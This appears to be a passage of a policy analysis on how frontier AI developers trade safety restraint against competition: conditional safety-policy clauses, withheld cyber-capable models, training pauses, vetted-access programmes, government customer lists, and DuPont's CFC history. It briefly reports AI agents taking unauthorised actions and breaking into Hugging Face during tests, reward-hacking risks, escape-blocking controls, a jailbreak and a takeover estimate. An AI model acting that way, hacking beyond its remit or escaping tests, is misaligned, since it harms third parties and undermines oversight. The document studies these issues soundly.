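Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety policies of this kind, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 policies also take competitors' actions into account.

| Policy | Condition | What the company may do |
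|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic no longer has a significant lead | End a delay |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt some of its own |

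OpenAI's clause is fairly narrow. Before relaxing anything, the company has to confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's clause is broader. It presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because, Google DeepMind argues, they do little for society unless everyone adopts them. The company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too.

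These clauses fit the stag hunt described earlier, in which a company wants to hold back only if its rivals do. They make sense for a company that expects others to be careful, but they also let one careless release weaken safeguards at other companies. If a developer with no policy released a dangerous model, OpenAI could consider relaxing its requirements, and Google DeepMind would have less reason to keep some of its safeguards. The clauses would work better if companies could verify each other's safeguards, because otherwise a company might relax its own on a mistaken suspicion that its rivals were careless.

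### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months after revising its policy, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. This is the clearest recent case of a developer withholding a finished model that customers wanted, and Anthropic had a clear lead when it did so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judges the improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview to be worth several ordinary release cycles.

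By July 2026 Anthropic was selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. It had therefore withheld this level of general ability from public sale for at most a few months, although it restricted the most dangerous cyber skills for longer. Its rapid growth in those months suggests it could afford the lost sales.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June of that year and then restricted OpenAI's too. The episode is little evidence of a company's willingness to hold back, because Anthropic had no choice and its main rival was soon restricted too.

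By August, Anthropic had a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and planned to use the new model only internally. It scored 1.5 points higher on one index of general ability, a gap equal to about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects this gap understates the new model's lead, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal research model many general skills. Competitors can't study or copy a model they can't use, so keeping it internal may even protect the company's lead.

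### The pauses after the summer's incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. The commitment was fairly limited, as OpenAI promised to stop reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it may learn to do so by cheating or doing damage.

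In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards as part of the tests, and in one case an outside tester had accidentally left a route to the internet open. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tended to keep believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

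Anthropic responded by stopping outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and it briefly stopped its own cyber tests too. It also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. It had resumed most of this training by the time it disclosed the pause at the start of September, but some high-risk exercises were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring.

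The two companies used part of the time to build new controls. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in April. While they were away, product teams stopped developing new features. Axios reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could go back. This is one of the few cases in which a safety measure visibly slowed product work, though Anthropic gave no estimate of lost revenue.

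Neither company seems to have lost much ground by pausing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about two weeks after its pause became public, and the model quickly won business customers from Anthropic. OpenAI had presumably finished most of Astra's training already, so any setback would have affected later models. Each company also lost less because its main rival was pausing around the same time, although neither had announced an agreement to pause together.

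More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development, and some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. The accidents explain the pauses at least as well, because a company whose agents have just broken into another company's computers has strong reasons to stop and fix the problem, including the threat of lawsuits.

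Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, called the changes "a good first step". But he told Nolan that companies were making ad hoc decisions to slow down, when the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. He also thought serious preventative controls were still missing.

### The announcements of November 30

Anthropic slowed down again, this time without an accident beforehand. In an essay on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. He also announced several other measures.

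| Measure | What Anthropic stops | What it can still do | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sell its existing models | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Waiting period | Using a new frontier model for research on improving future models | Use it for other work | First 14 days after training |
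| Staff moves | Some work on building models | Continue with the remaining staff | Indefinite for the first group |

The training delay and the release pause are separate, though news reports sometimes treated them as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay passage in which Amodei said the release pause had pushed back some launches because the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. Anthropic had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

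Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security work. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior leaders in building models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Moving them may well slow Anthropic's progress more than the six-week delay, because they could otherwise have spent months improving its models.

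Customers lost little at first, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and withdrew none of its models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The training delay will cost Anthropic sales later, when customers have to wait longer for the next generation.

It isn't clear that Anthropic's February policy required any of this. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which doesn't sound like a significant lead. But a few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said its AI met the company's threshold for dramatically speeding up its research. Under the 2025 policy, meeting a similar threshold would have required Anthropic to strengthen its security before continuing. The delay therefore looks a lot like what the old promise might have produced, except that Anthropic chose its length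 and can end it at any time.

Rivals gave no sign of stopping. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in the ability of its Gemini models to AI's help in improving itself. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards but called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### Was the delay real, and did it cost anything?

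A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and need its computers for the later stages of their training anyway. In that case the delay would be part of the company's normal cycle. Another reader replied that employees would probably expose a fake delay after such a public statement.

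Outsiders would struggle to test this suspicion because Anthropic doesn't publish a schedule for its training runs. Evaluators from METR and other organisations could in principle check, since they now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Even if the delay is genuine, Anthropic can use the computers in the meantime to serve customers or train existing models further, which reduces the cost.

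Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller-scale research would make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that the delay makes much difference to safety, and estimates from modelling that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company can lose sales through a delay without doing much to slow the arrival of dangerous AI, especially if its rivals continue.

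Anthropic was also progressing much faster than before when it slowed down. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, a year's worth of its earlier progress would take about six months, and only about seven and a half months even if all work had stopped for six weeks.

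The waiting period attracted the harshest criticism. Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 for itself. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models remain before AI escapes human control. Waiting 14 days each time would then give humanity 84 more days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its competitors do.

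A comment on StanislavKrym's post explains why Anthropic might disagree. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if Anthropic is first to build very powerful AI and 60% if another company is. If Anthropic's chance of being first is *q*, the overall chance of a good outcome is

0.6 + 0.2q

With *q* at one third, the chance is 66.7% if Anthropic stays in the race and 60% if it stops and nobody else changes course. On these numbers, Anthropic should continue.

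This result depends mostly on the assumption that nobody else changes course. If Anthropic's departure slowed the race or frightened governments into acting, and so raised the other companies' chance of success from 60% to 70%, stopping would be the better choice. The result also depends on whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals, as most people in the company presumably believe. If its advantage were five percentage points instead of 20, a much smaller improvement in its rivals' behaviour would justify stopping.

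Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic believed it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances compel it to act otherwise. He also argues that by staying at the front to set an example, Anthropic encourages others both to copy its safety practices and to race.

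The November measures look costly, mainly because of the people involved and the release pause, but the company gave no figures. It tried the stricter rules only in forms it could sustain if competitors ignored them.

### How quickly others catch up

Results from the UK AI Security Institute suggest how long Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity lasted. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to break through the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised a far more difficult simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

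The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. Still, the network was hardened, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the model probably overtook Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April, in cyberattacks within about five months. Anthropic had newer models by then, so the five months measure how quickly one withheld model lost its advantage, not how far Anthropic was behind OpenAI.

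Open-weight models take longer to catch up, but estimates of the gap vary.

| Estimate | Which models trail | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, in general ability | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo, the best American open-weight model, in general ability | About 6 months |
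| Amodei, November 2026 | Chinese models, compared with American ones | Rarely more than 6–12 months |

The first and second estimates are compatible, because a model can do well on general tests and still be much worse at long cyberattacks. Raschka compared Kimi only with publicly available closed models, so the gap to the best internal models is presumably larger. Amodei has a reason to stress the American lead, since a larger lead makes it easier to argue that American companies can slow down without falling behind, but his range is consistent with Epoch AI's.

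If Epoch AI's gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched its cyber skills between early October and early November 2026. That roughly fits what happened in October, when GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits, though that was probably easier than finding unknown flaws. By withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore gave defenders about half a year before anyone could download a comparable model, and less time before OpenAI had one.

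Gaps of this size can also change. A comment on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic felt able to delay because American companies had made it harder for Chinese developers to train models on their outputs. If so, better protection against copying and theft would help developers lose less ground in later delays. But a six-week delay still uses up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic could probably stay ahead after one such delay, but if it delayed every new generation by six weeks while its competitors kept going, it would lose a three-month lead after two or three models.

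## Selling a restricted capability to vetted customers

A developer that keeps a dangerous capability off general sale can still sell it to customers it trusts. The developer then earns back some of the lost income, and defenders can use the capability. Somebody has to decide which companies qualify, and in June 2026 the US government took over part of that decision.

### How a customer gets access

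The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) are typical. An administrator applies for the whole organisation, giving its legal name, address and registration number. The applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Independent researchers can apply for themselves.

Applicants also describe their security work. Anthropic wants more proof from red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A testing firm can show an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply evidence such as a recent test report. Red teams also need background checks, logins that resist phishing, and access keys that they replace at least every seven days.

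| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

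Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses in every tier. It keeps customers' data to check for misuse, normally for 30 days with Mythos models, though some customers are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

OpenAI puts similar conditions in its contract. Customers must report suspected misuse immediately and can't share or resell their access without written consent. OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. If someone uses a customer's access in breach of the terms and OpenAI has to compensate a third party, the customer must cover the cost, and the usual cap on the customer's liability doesn't apply. This gives customers a financial reason to guard their access, although the most they can lose is what they own.

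### The main programmes

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. This brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it announced that Glasswing members would move into the Specialized tier.

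Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, had reached thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by May. It is now part of a security product line called Daybreak and has two levels. Blue helps with everyday defence, and Red is the only way to get GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced, highly dangerous requests, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

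OpenAI became stricter with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what it calls the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines this level as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The table shows what OpenAI allowed at the end of November.

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
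|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

When OpenAI launched Astra, it gave full access to the model's cyber skills only to a small group of testers that included the US government. Ordinary customers got a model that refused 91.5% of requests in one cyber test, compared with 59% for Sol (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

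Biologists can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers advanced biology capabilities on Mythos 5.2. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't unlock biology.

### How much profit vetted sales recover

In the earlier example, withholding a capability for four months cost its developer $700 million. Suppose sales to vetted customers recover a share *r* of the monthly profit *g* during the *T* months before rivals catch up. The private cost then falls by

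r × g × T

With *g* at $100 million, *T* at 4 and *r* at 20%, the developer recovers $80 million, and restraint costs it $620 million.

Keeping existing customers could be worth even more. The $700 million included $400 million in other business from customers who left because the capability was missing. If a quarter of that came from banks and security companies that would stay with vetted access, the developer would keep another $100 million.

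The size of *r* depends on who wants the capability most. A bank with millions of lines of code may pay far more for a flaw-finding tool than a shop with a website. The table compares two invented markets, each worth $100 million a month in profit if the developer sold to everyone.

| | Concentrated demand | Spread-out demand |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit from each of 200 vetted buyers | $400,000 | $100,000 |
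| Monthly profit from each of 8,000 other buyers | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Share recovered, *r* | 80% | 20% |
| Profit recovered in four months | $320 million | $80 million |
| Remaining private cost | $380 million | $620 million |

The cost of vetting also favours large buyers. A thorough check costing $5,000 would use up half of what a small buyer in the first market would bring in over four months, but only 0.3% of what a large one would. A developer that wants small customers therefore needs a cheaper check, which will probably catch fewer impostors.

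When a restricted skill is useful to everyone, many kinds of customers want it. Ordinary programmers wanted Mythos Preview's coding ability as much as security teams did. Anthropic later separated these groups by selling the filtered Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted customers. OpenAI did much the same with Astra, which won business customers quickly despite its limits. A developer that can separate its customers this way loses only the profit on the blocked work, so *g* is much smaller than if it withheld the whole model.

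Some defenders who would use the capability well can't pay for it. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help them. Some of the customers willing to pay the most for a tool that writes exploits would be criminals, and the developer deliberately forgoes that revenue.

Judging by prices, vetted buyers don't pay a large premium for long. In April, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50, according to the listing site LLM Reference, and Anthropic now charges $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2, 68% less than for Mythos Preview. Newer models may be cheaper to run, but competition probably also helped lower prices. OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure on May 7, a month after Glasswing started. OpenAI's *Scaling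 Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that this model mainly refused security work less often than GPT-5.5, rather than doing it better.

Glasswing may well have lost money at first. If Mythos Preview had the same 75% gross margin as Anthropic's existing models, providing all $100 million of credits to partners would have cost the company about $25 million. But these programmes also have a commercial purpose. Forlini reports that OpenAI considers defensive security a critical source of revenue and has made it a priority for its new sales chief.

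### The government's list

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and officials were still working out the details when they intervened against Anthropic.

Anthropic announced Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12, it received an export control directive barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were American.

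The government didn't explain the danger in its directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws, which the company said other public models could find too. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process.

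The company had an obvious interest in playing the jailbreak down, but outside experts agreed with it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes a letter in which security leaders said GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

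On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, about 20 in all. OpenAI didn't name them, and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Hours later, Anthropic said the government would let it supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Fable stayed offline, even though it was the version with the stronger safeguards.

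The government could check a short list of Mythos customers, whereas Fable's safety depended on filters that officials apparently no longer trusted. Vetting can therefore let a company keep selling a capability when the government won't allow general release, though the company may need political approval for those sales.

Fable was back on sale in July, and OpenAI later sold Sol to ordinary customers with standard safeguards. But the US government kept a role in choosing customers. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies access to the most advanced models before public release. Membership was highly sought after, but the programme confused people outside the administration. Since October, Anthropic and the government have jointly reviewed every new applicant for Anthropic's Specialized tier.

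### Business lost to restrictions

Anthropic and OpenAI publish prices and some customer numbers, but no estimate of the sales they lose by restricting access. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, although Fable 5 was offline for the last 18 days of the quarter. This is weak evidence that the shutdown cost Anthropic little, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and there was little revenue to lose.

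Anthropic says that keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers". Banks and hospitals, for example, may have strict rules about where their data goes. The company plans to let eligible customers store the data on cloud systems they control, which should reduce these costs.

There is at least one clear case of leakage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the attack. The models refused, Forlini reports, so Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model instead. Anthropic's Defense tier now covers this kind of work, but even a two-day review is too slow for a company already under attack, so defenders need to get approval in advance.

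### Stolen access

Every approved user is another person whom a criminal could bribe, impersonate or hack. If 200 organisations each had 25 users, 5,000 people would have access. If each person had a 0.1% chance of misusing that access or losing control of it in a given year, the chance of at least one such case that year would be 99.3%.

The security rules should lower these odds and limit the damage. A stolen key that expires after seven days is much less useful than a permanent one. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, and it accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses. The developer can also close a compromised account, whereas it can't recall stolen model weights. But an attacker may need only a few hours to find a valuable flaw.

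Developers can reduce the danger further by selling the model's results instead of direct access. In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users receive the findings but can't tell Mythos to write an exploit. Some danger remains, because a list of unrepaired flaws would still be useful to anyone who stole it.

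### Smaller defenders

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its programme then had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of them. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that small and medium-sized companies could hardly ever use the most advanced American models because of high token costs and changing access rules. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that even CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, was missing from Anthropic's original list.

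Experts told Axios that defending against AI-driven attacks doesn't require the best models. That is probably true of a small company that hasn't installed last year's security fixes. It is less convincing for the maintainers of widely used software, who need to find unknown flaws before attackers do.

The developers' answer is to reach small companies through larger ones. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) lists partners such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, which can use OpenAI's restricted models to protect their customers. The partners keep control of the models, so OpenAI has far fewer users to vet. A small company still has to pay the partner, but it may lack the staff to use the model itself.

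### Favouritism and marketing

Access to models now gives security companies a competitive advantage, alongside talent and data. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that this makes AI companies a new centre of power in the industry. The AI companies also sell security products. Anthropic's code scanner ran on Mythos 5 from August, but in early October Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications to its verification programme from companies that wanted to build similar products. It has since opened applications for some defensive products.

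Government approval can be even less transparent. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the administration was choosing customers "company by company", with "No law. No process. No oversight."

Published criteria help make vetting fairer. Anthropic lists the evidence it accepts and the main reasons it may refuse an organisation, such as doing most of its work for military or law enforcement customers. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, but Anthropic still makes the decision. An independent body with a right of appeal would be fairer. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing, but it didn't mention appeals.

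Exclusivity is also good publicity. Escape, a security company, announced on consecutive days that it had joined OpenAI's programme and then Anthropic's. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, complained that Amodei had told Washington he had created "a cyber weapon called Mythos" and got everyone worried. But a developer can benefit from the publicity and still be right about the danger. Even Sacks conceded there was some truth to Amodei's claim, and partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which is hard to dismiss as advertising.

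### Wider access as rivals catch up

Anthropic gave Mythos-class models to about 50 organisations in April and about 200 in June. In August it let all its large business customers scan their code with Mythos 5, and in October it gave individuals who passed its checks direct access to Mythos 5.1. Over the same months, OpenAI released increasingly capable cyber models. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) notes that one upgrade came in June, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government.

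If a company widens access as rivals catch up, the timing doesn't show its motive. A company worried about losing customers would do this, but so would one that cared only about safety, because keeping a capability from defenders does more harm than good once attackers can get it elsewhere. Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

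A better test is whether a company tightens access when it builds something more dangerous. OpenAI did so with Astra, and again with GPT-6.2 Astra, for customers who had only Blue access. But it loosened access for a smaller group. After researchers complained about refusals, OpenAI raised the share of the advanced requests completed from 57.3% in GPT-5.5-Cyber to 95% in the next version.

Wider access also makes vetting harder. If reviewers wrongly approve one applicant in 1,000, a programme with 200 members will probably contain no impostors, but one with the hundreds of thousands of defenders Anthropic has in mind would contain hundreds.

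## When the firm that holds back owns the replacement

Selling to vetted customers recovers part of the profit a developer gives up by withholding a capability. A company that owns a safer replacement may do better, because a rule against the dangerous product can hurt its rivals more than it hurts the company. The usual example is DuPont, which came to support limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. DuPont's replacements were less ready than people often suppose, and AI developers own little that is comparable.

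### How a rule can pay

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, models a regulator that announces a standard, lets companies look for cheaper ways to meet it, and then revises the standard based on what they find. Finding a cheap method makes a stricter standard more likely, which gives a monopolist a reason not to look. But a company may welcome a stricter standard if its competitors would pay more to meet it. Whirlpool, for instance, designed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency rules.

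Suppose two companies sell the same product, and the price is $100 minus $1 for every million units they sell between them. If one company's cost per unit is *c* and its rival's is *d*, a standard formula gives its yearly profit in millions of dollars:

(100 − 2c + d)² / 9

Both companies start with a hazardous product that costs $40 to make. One of them, the innovator, develops a safe version that costs $45.

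| | Innovator's unit cost | Rival's unit cost | Innovator's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell the hazardous product | $40 | $40 | $400 million | $400 million |
| Only the innovator switches | $45 | $40 | $278 million | $469 million |
| A rule makes both switch, and the rival's version is expensive | $45 | $60 | $544 million | $69 million |
| A rule makes both switch, and the rival's version is as good | $45 | $45 | $336 million | $336 million |

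The innovator loses $122 million a year by switching alone but gains $144 million if a rule makes its rival switch too. It therefore has a good reason to lobby for the rule, but little reason to switch first unless doing so makes the rule more likely. In this model, the innovator gains only if the rule raises its rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own. Customers pay for part of the gain, as the price rises from $60 to about $68.

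### DuPont's long resistance

CFCs don't burn and are not very toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also lobbied against early regulation. Consumers wanted faster action, and Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975. Other brands followed, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Most European governments did not, so European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the American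 ban cost DuPont and other US producers an estimated 20% of the world market. The ban also left them with spare capacity, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade.

DuPont looked for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s. It spent some $70 million according to Falkner (2005), *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, but $15 million according to Linden (1993), *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*. The company nearly stopped this research once Ronald Reagan's election made further regulation unlikely. Customers wouldn't pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

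DuPont also helped organise an alliance of CFC producers and users, which had small businesses in every congressional district to speak for it. Its representatives told scientists that the CFC market was mature, although Linden finds that output was growing by roughly 7% a year.

### The change of position

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began to calculate the effects of continued growth in CFC production, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont announced its support for international limits on production. But it wanted something close to a freeze, and American producers complained loudly when negotiators went further. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, required them to halve CFC use by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that did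 not join.

In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and it later set 2000 as the target. It did not have a tested replacement for the main refrigerants. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that substitutes for key uses were at least five years away. DuPont's leading candidate still had to pass safety tests, and another, intended for cleaning electronics, had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

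### What DuPont stood to gain

CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, and Falkner describes their profit margins as below average, though neither he nor Maxwell and Briscoe give an exact figure. The substitutes were harder to make, and plants for them cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont could expect fewer competitors and higher margins.

Estimates of the substitutes' prices varied widely. Maxwell and Briscoe cite projections of 5 to 10 times the price of ordinary CFCs. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put CFCs at $2,250 a tonne. It assumed that HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, would cost twice as much, and that HFCs, which contain no chlorine, would cost three times as much. Customers could afford these increases because the refrigerant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

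Producers could also profit from the limits without selling substitutes, because a cap on production makes the remaining CFCs scarce. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought this could bring them $7.2 billion in extra profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. DuPont said it expected no windfall.

Congress took much of this windfall through a tax, which the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *CFC Phaseout* puts at $1.37 a pound in 1990, or about $3,020 a tonne. At the National Academies' prices, the tax raised the cost of CFCs to $5,270 a tonne, above the $4,500 for HCFCs, which helped the substitutes compete.

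### Profit, science or fear of regulation

Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise profit, arguing that DuPont backed international rules because it expected its research skills to give it an advantage in a more lucrative market. In their view, the 1988 promise only sped up a decision the company had effectively made in 1986.

DuPont's managers said they had followed the science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but if the company had worked out the commercial side two years earlier, they would have had little need to discuss it that week.

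A stronger version of the profit story is that DuPont had already made a secret breakthrough. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, told Grist (2011) that this was false and that the important advances came after the treaty. He traced the story to a 1993 article that relied on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival.

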